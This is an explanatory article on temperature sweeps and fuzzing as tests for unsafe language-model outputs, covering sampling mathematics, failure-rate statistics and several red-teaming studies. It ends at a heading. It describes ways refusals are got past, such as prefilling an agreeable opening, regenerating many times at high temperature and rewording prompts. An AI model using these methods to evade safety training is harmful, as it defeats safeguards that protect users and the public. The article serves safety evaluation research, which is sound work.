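# Temperature sweeps and fuzzing as tests for unsafe language model outputs

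## What are temperature sweeps and fuzzing?

Temperature sweeps and fuzzing are two ways of testing whether a language model will produce unsafe text. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. But most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. A temperature sweep repeats the same requests many times across a planned range of randomness settings and counts the unsafe replies. Fuzzing makes random changes to the request, or to the model itself, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A few details of how a model turns numbers into words determine what each method measures.

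### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of usually tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply or when the reply reaches a length limit.

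Temperature enters just before the softmax. The software divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, so the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the model's own distribution stands as it is. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two limits: as $T$ approaches zero the draw always takes the highest-scoring token, which is greedy decoding, and as $T$ grows without bound every token becomes equally likely.

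Suppose a model is about to begin its reply to a harmful request, and only two first tokens are in play: "refuse", with a logit of 6, and "comply", with a logit of 2. (In a real model these would be the openings of an apology and of an answer.) With two tokens the formula shrinks to

$$p_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(6-2)/T}}$$

so only the gap of 4 between the scores matters. At $T = 1$ the chance of "comply" is 1 in about 56, or 1.8%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, and at $T = 0.5$ the chance falls to about 0.03%. It is 6.5% at $T = 1.5$ and 12% at $T = 2$. Greedy decoding never picks it. The model's scores are identical in all of these cases, and "refuse" stays the likelier token at every temperature.

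One token can matter this much because every later token depends on the ones before it. In *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) supplied the opening words of an agreeable reply and had the model continue from there. Llama-3-8b-instruct, a small model from Meta, then fulfilled 76% of the requests, up from 22%. Google's Gemma-7b-it went from 18% to 37%, so the effect of the opening varies a lot between models.

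### The other sampling options

Temperature is one of several options in a sampling setting. Most of the others exist because of a problem with plain random draws. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traced this problem to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are drawn often enough to derail the text. Three of the options below address this by discarding part of the vocabulary before the draw.

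- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The set is small when the model strongly favours one token and large when it doesn't.
- **Min-p** keeps every token that is at least some fixed fraction as probable as the top one. With a fraction of 10%, a top token at 0.8 sets the floor at 0.08, and a top token at 0.05 sets it at 0.005.
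- **Repetition penalty** lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. *CTRL* (2019) proposed it so that near-greedy decoding would not loop.
- **The random seed** is the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed with the same settings should reproduce the same draws, although in practice even greedy runs sometimes differ.

Top-k, top-p, min-p and greedy decoding can reduce a rare token's probability to zero. A temperature above zero or a repetition penalty makes a token more or less likely but still leaves it some chance of being chosen.

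Software differs in how it combines these options. vLLM, a program that many researchers use to run models, leaves all three truncation options off by default and sets the temperature to 1. At temperature zero, it uses greedy decoding and turns truncation off, since there is nothing left to truncate. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) explains that the order of operations also matters. Dividing all logits by the same number never changes their ranking, so top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities, which temperature changes, so they keep more tokens at higher temperatures when applied after temperature. llama.cpp, another popular program for running models, applies them before temperature by default, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens they keep. *Long-Context Generation Is a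 Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that the top-p set also grows much faster with temperature than the min-p set.

The two-token example shows how much this can do to a test. The chance of "comply" under three arrangements is:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.95, after temperature | Top-p 0.95, before temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
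| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 0 |

In the middle column, "comply" has zero probability until the temperature reaches about 1.36, where it jumps to 5%. In the last column it never appears, because "refuse" already has 98% of the probability before temperature is applied. If a tester reports "no failures up to temperature 2" without giving the truncation setting, readers can't tell whether the result is due to the model or the truncation.

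### Unsafe outputs and judges

An unsafe output is a response that breaks the tester's written policy. When a model ought to refuse a request, a response usually breaks the policy if it gives real help. Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with a refusal or carries an ethical disclaimer. They count it as a refusal if it begins by agreeing but provides nothing usable, or if it is gibberish. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) uses three labels: refuse, partial (limited information with caveats) and comply.

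The judge is the person, program or model that applies the policy to each response. Testers use human labels as the standard for checking programs and models, but a sweep produces far too many responses for people to read, so the judge is usually another language model. Judges make mistakes, and changing the judge can change the results.

A failure rate means little without the policy that defines failure, and that policy is a choice. GPT-4o, for example, fulfilled 30% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 11% for a late-2023 version of the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's decision to let the newer model discuss more sensitive topics and give more advice, so many of those fulfilments are behaviour the developer wanted.

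### A sweep, step by step

Larsen's experiment is a convenient example because it is small enough to describe in full. It starts with a fixed list of 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two public test collections. The grid of sampling settings consists of the temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Each combination of a prompt and a setting is a cell, and the tester draws K responses in every cell. Larsen drew five, one for each of five random seeds. That makes 20 responses per prompt for each model, or 70,080 responses across four open-weight models. A judge then labels each response.

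The last step is to summarise the labels, and different summaries give different numbers. In a test of ten prompts with five responses each, one prompt might get an unsafe response all five times, another only once, and the other eight never. The per-response failure rate is then 6 out of 50, or 12%. The at-least-once rate, the share of prompts with one or more unsafe responses, is 20%. The flip rate, the share of prompts whose label changes between runs, is 10%, because only the second prompt gets both safe and unsafe responses. Larsen also computes a stability score for each prompt, the share of its 20 responses that carry the most common label. One request for copyrighted text drew 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, for a score of 0.55.

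Testers have to decide which settings to include in the grid. Some vary more than the temperature. *SafeChain* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, also varied top-p and top-k. The grid should at least cover the settings that users encounter. La Rosa found in July 2026 that common default temperatures ran from 0.6 (the configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) through 0.8 (llama.cpp) to 1.0 (the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic), although Mistral recommended 0.15 for its instruct models.

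A sweep that goes to high temperatures needs a separate label for incoherent text. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models on ordinary exam questions, and six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the harder of two tests when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost 10 points at most. The six lost accuracy because more of their replies ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. A labelling model read a sample of the cut-off replies from the worst-affected model at 1.3 and marked every one as degenerate text. These were not safety tests, but a reply to a harmful request can break down in the same way, and a judge with only two labels will count the nonsense as a refusal.

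### Where the word "fuzzing" comes from

The word "fuzzing" comes from software testing. In the University of Wisconsin's *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, computer scientist Barton Miller describes working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm one night in the autumn of 1988. Noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed common Unix programs. He set the problem as a project for his graduate course and picked the name "fuzz" to suggest random, unstructured data. Three groups of students tried it, and two failed to crash anything.

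In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed streams of random characters to 88 standard programs on seven versions of Unix. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung. Their generator could save its output and accept a seed, so anyone could repeat a crash and look for its cause. They presented the method as a low-effort complement to systematic testing and did not claim it could replace such testing.

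Classic fuzzing had one large advantage over its descendants, a simple pass criterion. According to UW-Madison's project web page, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and otherwise passes, whether or not its output makes sense. A language model that gives dangerous advice hasn't crashed, so someone has to read the advice to know that anything went wrong. Even the simple criterion takes some judgement, though. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested programs written by AI with updated versions of the original tools, and had to check reported hangs by hand because a program waiting for more input looks much like one that is stuck.

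### Three things that people call fuzzing

Applied to language models, the word covers three different operations.

Some testers use "fuzzing" to mean sending the same prompt to the same model under many seeds and sampling settings. This is just a sweep, perhaps with settings picked at random instead of from a grid.

Others vary the prompt by misspelling words, changing the formatting, rephrasing the request or translating it, and check whether the model still refuses. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, which gave 8,800 more. They planned the rewritings rather than generating them at random, but one of them, misspelling, is close to Miller's line noise. Misspelling changed the share of fulfilled requests by −2 to +12 percentage points across eight models.

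The third operation adds small random numbers, called noise, to a model's weights or activations. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. The tester then runs the model as usual. This requires access to the model's internals, so in practice the tester must use an open-weight model or work with the developer.

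Using "sweep" for the first operation and "fuzzing" for the other two is clearer, because sweeps and fuzzing test different things. A sweep leaves the logits for the first token at 6 and 2 and changes only how the token is sampled from them, so any output it finds was already possible from the unmodified model on that exact prompt. Changed wording or internal noise can move the logits themselves. If they move to 3.9 and 4.1, even greedy decoding picks "comply". When a changed prompt causes this, the result still shows how the model people use behaves, since users misspell things too. Internal noise creates a damaged copy of the model, so applying the result to the original requires a further argument.

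### Why benchmarks long relied on one run

Most safety benchmarks used neither temperature sweeps nor fuzzing. They sent each prompt once and scored the single response, and some made that run as close to deterministic as they could. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a prominent example, an early version of an industry consortium's benchmark that collected one response from each of 13 models to each of 43,090 test prompts, at a temperature of 0.01. According to the paper, the low temperature was chosen to reduce variation between responses, and it also makes unusual and potentially unsafe responses less likely.

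This setting is sensible for reproducibility but close to the worst possible choice for finding failures, because it suppresses the unsafe responses that the benchmark is meant to count. In the two-token example, the chance of "comply" at a temperature of 0.01 is less than 10^-170. The benchmark also left top-p at its default of 0.7, which, if applied after the temperature, would cut off "comply" at every temperature below about 4.7. The benchmark's best grade, "low risk", required that at most 0.1% of responses be unsafe. With no truncation, a model tested only on prompts like the one in the example would earn that grade at a temperature of 0.5 and miss it by a factor of 18 at a temperature of 1. Xie and colleagues record that the benchmark's developers listed the temperature as a limitation and acknowledged that models might give a higher proportion of unsafe responses at a higher one.

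Benchmarks differed in the temperatures they used. SORRY-Bench sampled once per prompt at 0.7, because that setting was common in earlier work and closer to real use. TrustLLM chose 1.0, partly to catch worse cases. Xie and colleagues wrote that models should ideally be tested at a whole range of settings, but that they lacked the resources to do it. Repeated sampling would also have been expensive, since twenty responses per prompt would have increased the MLCommons collection from 560,170 responses to more than 11 million, each of which needed a label.

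When Xie and colleagues repeated their benchmark three times on 26 models, the overall fulfilment rates barely changed. Switching from temperature 0.7 to greedy decoding changed the rates of six models by at most 5 percentage points. These results are decent support for using a single run to rank models by their average. They are much weaker evidence about individual prompts, because the overall rate stays the same if ten prompts switch from refusal to fulfilment between two runs and ten others switch the opposite way.

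## Why do many runs find failures that one run misses?

A single run gives each prompt one chance to fail. If a model fails on some prompt 1% of the time, one run will miss the failure 99 times out of 100, and a second run will probably miss it too. A few hundred runs will almost certainly catch it. This is why repeated sampling works, and also why its headline numbers are easy to misread.

### The chance of at least one failure

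Let $p$ be the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that one response to a given prompt at a given setting is unsafe. Each response is then safe with probability $1-p$. If the responses are independent, all $K$ of them are safe with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of getting at least one unsafe response is 1% for one sample, about 60% for 90 samples and 98% for 392. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the first two figures in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to point out that the model does not get worse during the test. Each response still has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and the total chance rises only because the tester takes more samples.

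If each sample has probability $p$ of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure grows almost in proportion to the number of samples at first, then levels off. As a rule of thumb, $1/p$ samples give about a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and $3/p$ samples give about 95%. When $p$ is 1%, ten samples give a 9.6% chance, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) uses the 63% point to define how hard a question is for a model that gets several attempts at it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of clean trials needed to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%.

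The sampling setting affects the formula only by changing $p$. In the two-token example, where "refuse" led "comply" by 4 points, the chance of "comply" was 1.8% at a temperature of 1 and 0.03% at 0.5. The chance of getting "comply" at least once in fifty samples is therefore 60% at a temperature of 1 and less than 2% at 0.5. About 54 samples at the lower temperature give the same chance as one sample at the higher temperature. Under greedy decoding $p$ is zero, so more samples will not produce "comply".

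### Why the average isn't enough

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. For a test with $n$ prompts, the expected at-least-once rate is the average of the formula over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

This depends on how the failure probabilities are spread across the prompts, which the per-response failure rate doesn't reveal. Consider three imaginary models that each give unsafe responses 20% of the time. The first always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never fails on the rest. The second fails 40% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The third fails 20% of the time on every prompt. Their at-least-once rates are:

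| Samples per prompt | A fifth of prompts always fail | Half of prompts fail 40% of the time | Every prompt fails 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% | 67% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| 50 | 20% | 50% | over 99.9% |

These models would get the same safety score on a benchmark that samples once, but they differ in how safe they are when a user presses "regenerate". A user who gets a refusal from the first model will keep getting refusals, while almost any user can get almost anything from the third within a dozen tries.

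Nguyen and colleagues warn that putting the average failure rate into the formula doesn't generally give the correct at-least-once rate. For a given average, the at-least-once rate is highest when every prompt has the same failure probability, so this shortcut gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the failure probability as an unknown that varies between prompts. Statistical models that extrapolate from small budgets to large ones make the same assumption.

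Failures can be concentrated in prompt-model pairs that fail nearly every time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 prompts to four models, three times each, at a temperature of 0. On average 14.4% of responses failed, and 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three samples. If every pair had the same 14.4% chance of failing, only 63% would have produced no failure. If each pair either always failed or never did, 85.6% would have produced none. The observed 81.7% is much closer to the second figure, as expected at temperature 0, where repeated responses should be nearly identical.

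Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of samples per prompt, and concludes that small samples underestimate the risk. That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's own statistical model, which treats each response as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failing. In that model, more samples raise the at-least-once rate, but the expected share of unsafe responses is the same for three samples as for a hundred, and a small sample only makes the estimate noisier. A real rise in that share would need another explanation.

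### The 49-setting experiment

The best evidence on how these two rates behave in a real model comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). By their account, a 2023 study drew several responses at each of 49 sampling settings, counted a prompt as a failure if the top-scoring response was unsafe, and concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. They suspected that much of the effect came from the number of responses, and re-ran the experiment to check.

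They used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and 100 harmful prompts from a public collection called MaliciousInstruct. The 49 settings varied the temperature (up to 1.0), top-k and top-p. At every setting they drew 49 responses to each prompt, so they could compare 49 samples from one setting with one sample from each of 49 settings. They then added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, for a total of 249,900 responses per model. They judged the responses with a small language model trained in the earlier study to classify them.

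At each setting, they calculated the single-sample rate, which is the same as the per-response failure rate, and the at-least-once rate over the 49 responses. They computed the at-least-once rate in two ways. In the first, the judge labeled all 49 responses. In the second, a separate scoring model picked the worst response and the judge labeled only that one. The second method gave only modestly lower rates.

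On the 13B model, the single-sample rate stayed near 0.2 at almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The at-least-once rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p, all of which make the output more random when increased. A tester who looked only at the single-sample rate would conclude that the setting hardly matters, even though it greatly affects the at-least-once rate.

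The single-sample rate of the 7B model, a smaller model from the same family, rose more clearly with temperature, so the flat average is a finding about only one model. The paper reports the flat average in its main text and the 7B result in its appendix. Both models are old, and sweeps on newer ones are needed to show how far either pattern holds.

### What a higher temperature does to individual prompts

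Raising the temperature can increase the at-least-once rate while the average failure rate stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues showed why by estimating every prompt's failure probability at every setting and plotting the distribution. At low temperatures, many prompts had a failure probability of effectively zero. As the temperature rose, many of these prompts gained a small chance of failing, while many others became less likely to fail. The two shifts roughly cancelled in the average but not in the at-least-once rate. Over 49 samples, a prompt whose failure probability drops from 90% to 60% will still almost certainly fail at least once, while a prompt that rises from 0% to 5% now has a 92% chance of doing so.

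The two-token example produces the same pattern. Suppose that for four prompts in five "refuse" leads "comply" by 4 points, and for the fifth "comply" leads by 4 points. With no truncation, the results are:

| Temperature | Failure probability, four in five prompts | Failure probability, one in five prompts | Per-response failure rate | At least once in 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
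| 0.5 | 0.03% | 99.97% | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 21% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 24% | 97% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 27% | 99.8% |

A higher temperature shrinks every token's lead, so all the probabilities move toward the middle. The average barely changes until the temperature is high, but the at-least-once rate more than triples between temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Real prompts have many different gaps and thousands of possible first tokens, so they are unlikely to give these exact numbers, but the softmax formula alone produces the overall pattern.

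Orly and colleagues measured such curves much more finely, but on coding, maths and reasoning questions rather than safety. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, on four open-weight models. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solved it at temperature zero and became less reliable as the temperature rose, or it never solved it at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then declined. With "solved" replaced by "answered unsafely", these patterns match the two groups of prompts in the table, except that the table doesn't show the decline at high temperatures because it has no category for replies that turn into nonsense.

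The best temperature differed between questions, so spreading samples over several temperatures may help. However, the best possible mix beat any single fixed temperature by only about 10% for at least some values of $K$, and choosing one temperature to suit the value of $K$ gave much of the same gain. If unsafe responses behave like correct answers, which may not be true, a tester with a fixed budget loses little by using one well-chosen temperature.

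### Asking the same thing 50 times

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeated sampling on a second set of 160 prompts, which another research group had written to compare 17 jailbreaks (ways of rewording or altering a request to get past a model's refusals). They left the prompts unchanged, set the temperature to 2.0 and drew 50 responses to each prompt. The at-least-once rate was 0.83.

The other group had reported 0.31 for a single response to the same unmodified prompts on Llama 2 7B chat. The best of its 17 jailbreaks reached 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, repeating the unmodified prompts seems to have worked about as well as the best jailbreak, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a baseline that any new jailbreak should beat.

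It isn't clear which model produced the 0.83. The main text attributes it to the 7B model, but the appendix describes runs of these prompts on the 13B model. A bigger problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues point out, is that many of the 160 prompts aren't really harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that gives them hasn't failed. They also checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven and wouldn't break it in two. The 0.83 is best read as the share of prompts that the model answered, in the judge's view, at least once. The share of harmful requests that it fulfilled at least once could be much lower.

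### The setting or the number of samples?

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the setting alone doesn't produce the high failure rates. They attribute these rates to a random setting combined with a count that registers any success among many samples.

In the toy table, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 and drawing one sample increases the failure rate from 20% to 27%. Drawing 49 samples at temperature 0 leaves the rate at 20%, while drawing 49 samples at temperature 2 raises it to 99.8%. Neither change does much alone because the higher temperature introduces small probabilities of failure, and the extra samples make those failures more likely to be observed.

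Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B through Ollama, a program for running models locally, with its default temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40 and top-p of 0.9. With one response per request, none of their three judges found any failures. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests that produced at least one failure was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The judge that gave 100% checks only for refusal phrases, so it counts nonsense as a failure. The judge that gave 50% was a language model applying a published scoring guide, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%.

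One run can find no failures even if 50% of requests fail at least once in 100 runs with the same settings and prompts. If all 50 requests had the same failure probability, 0.7% per sample would be enough to give each one a 50% chance of failing at least once in 100 samples. A single run over the 50 requests would then find no failures about 71% of the time.

On this evidence, many runs find failures that one run misses mainly because they draw more samples, as long as the setting lets the samples differ. A high temperature isn't necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues are right that a higher at-least-once rate doesn't show that a typical response has become more dangerous, but they slightly understate the effect of the setting. With the number of samples fixed at 49, their at-least-once rate still rose with temperature, and on the 7B model the single-sample rate rose too. The evidence also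 comes from one family of models from 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests and a judge that nobody had validated for the task.

The rate that matters depends on how the model is used. The per-response rate applies to someone who asks a chatbot one question. Something closer to the at-least-once rate applies to a person who wants harmful help and is willing to regenerate the response many times, or to a developer whose product handles the same request a million times.

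### Why the opening words settle so much

A 300-token reply involves 300 random draws, but in practice most of the risk is in the first few, so a single reply gives the model fewer chances to go wrong than its length suggests. The earlier experiment in which Xie and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening showed how strongly those first tokens can steer the rest.

Part of the reason is how safety training changes a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the token probabilities of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their base models at each position in a response to a harmful request, and found much larger differences over the first few tokens than later. Even a base model with no safety training is likely to continue safely if someone starts its response with a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look safe just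 by making refusal openings more likely, and the paper argues that current models probably take this shortcut. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also describes the first few tokens as a learned shortcut for safety, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token usually falls within the first 20 tokens of a reply.

So under repeated sampling, a prompt's failure probability is roughly the probability that the reply opens with something other than a refusal. Sampling 50 replies draws the opening 50 times, whereas a single reply draws it once, however long it is. The two-token example is also more realistic than it looks, because a few early scores can largely determine the outcome.

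The opening of a response doesn't fully determine whether the rest is harmful. Xie and colleagues' labels allow for replies that refuse at first and then help, and for replies that start to help and then refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness grows stronger as a harmful response continues. The signal mostly stays hidden in ordinary output, but it emerges and often triggers a refusal when the marker that normally begins the assistant's turn is inserted partway through a response. Models that write out their reasoning first may also decide whether to comply during that reasoning, rather than in the first words of the answer.

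### When samples are not independent

The formula requires responses to a given prompt at a given setting to be independent of each other. Ordinary sampling meets this condition if every response starts from the original prompt with fresh random numbers, but several common practices break it.

The simplest mistake is to reuse the random seed. If the software applies the seed, all $K$ responses are identical and the test is equivalent to one with $K = 1$. Nguyen and colleagues list their seed as 0 and don't explain how they made the 100 responses differ. The responses must have differed, since the at-least-once rate rose from zero, but readers can't check that they were independent draws.

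Greedy decoding should also give $K$ copies, and usually comes close. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a setting with top-k at 1, which allows only the top token, and still saw occasional differences. Two runs of one prompt differed by a few words and then continued in the same way. They suspect that the number format and splitting the model across several graphics cards caused the differences. Because of these differences, some prompts had failure rates strictly between 0 and 1, when only 0 and 1 should be possible. Broadwater reports 100 unique samples for every prompt even at temperature 0. That would be far more variation than Chouldechova and colleagues saw, and it is hard to explain unless the check counted records instead of texts.

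Asking again within the same conversation differs from regenerating because the earlier refusal becomes part of the text that the model continues. A refusal opening makes a safe continuation more likely, so the second answer will presumably tend to follow the first. The formula also fails for adaptive attacks, in which each new prompt depends on the last response, because $p$ changes from one attempt to the next.

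Stopping at the first failure saves money and doesn't change the at-least-once rate, but it distorts the per-response rate because prompts that fail easily contribute few responses, while prompts that never fail contribute all $K$. If a tester allows up to 50 samples per prompt and stops at the first failure, only 0.5% of the responses collected from the imaginary model that always fails on a fifth of the prompts would be unsafe, when the true rate is 20%.

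A subtler problem arises when testers pool the responses to many prompts and calculate a margin of error as if each response were a separate piece of evidence. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so they carry less information than their number suggests. If each prompt has $m$ responses and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt, the effective number of responses is the actual number divided by

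$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt, across several models and conditions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, which meant dividing the number of responses by 5.15, so they carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The paper's original margins of error were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a social science method that makes this correction automatically.

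The effect can be much larger in safety sweeps at low temperatures. When every prompt either always fails or never does, the correlation is 1 and 50 responses to a prompt count as one. When every prompt has the same failure probability, the correlation is zero and all 50 count. Chouldechova and colleagues had 4,900 responses at each setting but only 100 prompts. Repeated responses barely differ at the coldest settings, so their rate of 0.2 there has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way as an estimate for harmful requests in general. Narrowing that margin would take more prompts, since more responses per prompt would hardly change it. Comparisons between their settings are more precise because the prompts are the same.

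## What happens to refusals when the temperature is raised?

A higher temperature makes models less consistent about refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't reliably make them more harmful on average. The share of unsafe responses rises in some sweeps, stays level in others and occasionally falls. These findings are compatible, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Refusals become less consistent

Larsen's sweep, which collected five responses to each of 876 harmful requests at each of four temperatures, gives the most detailed figures. Larsen published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026 with different numbers, so older summaries may not match the figures below. The four open-weight models tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled each response as refuse, partial or comply. A prompt counts as a flip at a given temperature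 if its five responses did not all get the same label.

| Flip rate at temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rate over the four models rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Qwen3 8B's rate changed most between temperatures 0 and 0.3, while Llama 3.1 8B's was still rising at 1.0. The rates at temperature 0 are above zero because neither greedy decoding nor the judge is perfectly repeatable. Pooling all 20 responses to a prompt gives higher rates, from 18% to 28% depending on the model, partly because a larger set of responses is more likely to include one that differs.

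A single response with a different label is enough to count as a flip, so these rates can make the responses seem less consistent than they are. At a temperature of 1.0, an average of 94.2% of the responses to a prompt still had that prompt's most common label, compared with 97.7% at temperature 0.

Much of the flipping is also between refusals and partial answers. With three labels, the pooled flip rate averaged 24.9% across the four models. Larsen recomputed it with two labels, as many benchmarks use, and it fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and 11.4% when they counted as safe. The 11.4% figure means that about one prompt in nine sometimes got full compliance and sometimes didn't.

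The flip rate also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled rate was 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. For the two models whose responses both judges labelled, keeping only the responses on which they agreed reduced the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating that drop as a measure of judge error, since the filter also removes responses that really were borderline.

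Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found the same pattern in a larger sweep. They tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, and a panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 responses. Their measure of decision instability, DFR (presumably short for decision flip rate), reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.0 among the more vulnerable models. The average attack success rate changed only modestly. The 53.0% can't be compared with Larsen's 23.6% unless both studies sampled the same number of responses per prompt, because flip rates grow with that number.

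Prasad and Pal also tested whether high temperatures do more damage to compressed models. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. The sweep ran models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Going down to 4 bits left the attack success rate the same or lower for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. An index of how the two changes combine ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative value means that together they do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Temperature and quantization therefore don't systematically make each other worse. Testers can probably sweep the temperature on the version of a model that they plan to deploy, without testing every temperature at every precision, at least if the model refuses reliably to begin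 with.

### Which requests flip

Larsen sorted the 876 prompts into 12 categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 requests about hacking, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests also had the highest rate of full compliance, 45.9%. Larsen suggests that responses vary when it is unclear whether an answer does any harm, which seems right. Training data probably contains many clear examples of refusing to encourage self-harm and far fewer clear rules on how much of a song a model may quote.

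The category figures need some caution because they imply about 132 unstable prompts in the copyright, hacking and misinformation categories, while the paper's highest total for any one model across all categories is about 125. The categories may overlap, or the analysis may use different data from the headline results. The ranking is probably still right, because the gap between copyright and the other categories is so wide.

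The overall flip rate may overstate how often these models switch between refusing and complying with requests that most people would call dangerous. About 100 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that they flipped. They make up 11% of the whole set, which is nearly half of the 24.9% average flip rate. A benchmark without copyright requests would have produced a much lower rate for the same models, so flip rates should be broken down by category or at least accompanied by a figure that excludes copyright.

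Larsen also looked for features of the wording that predict instability. Prompts with words like "hack" or "bomb" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18), and prompts with several sentences were slightly less stable (−0.21). Larsen presents these weak correlations as leads to follow up.

### Average harm can rise, stay flat or fall

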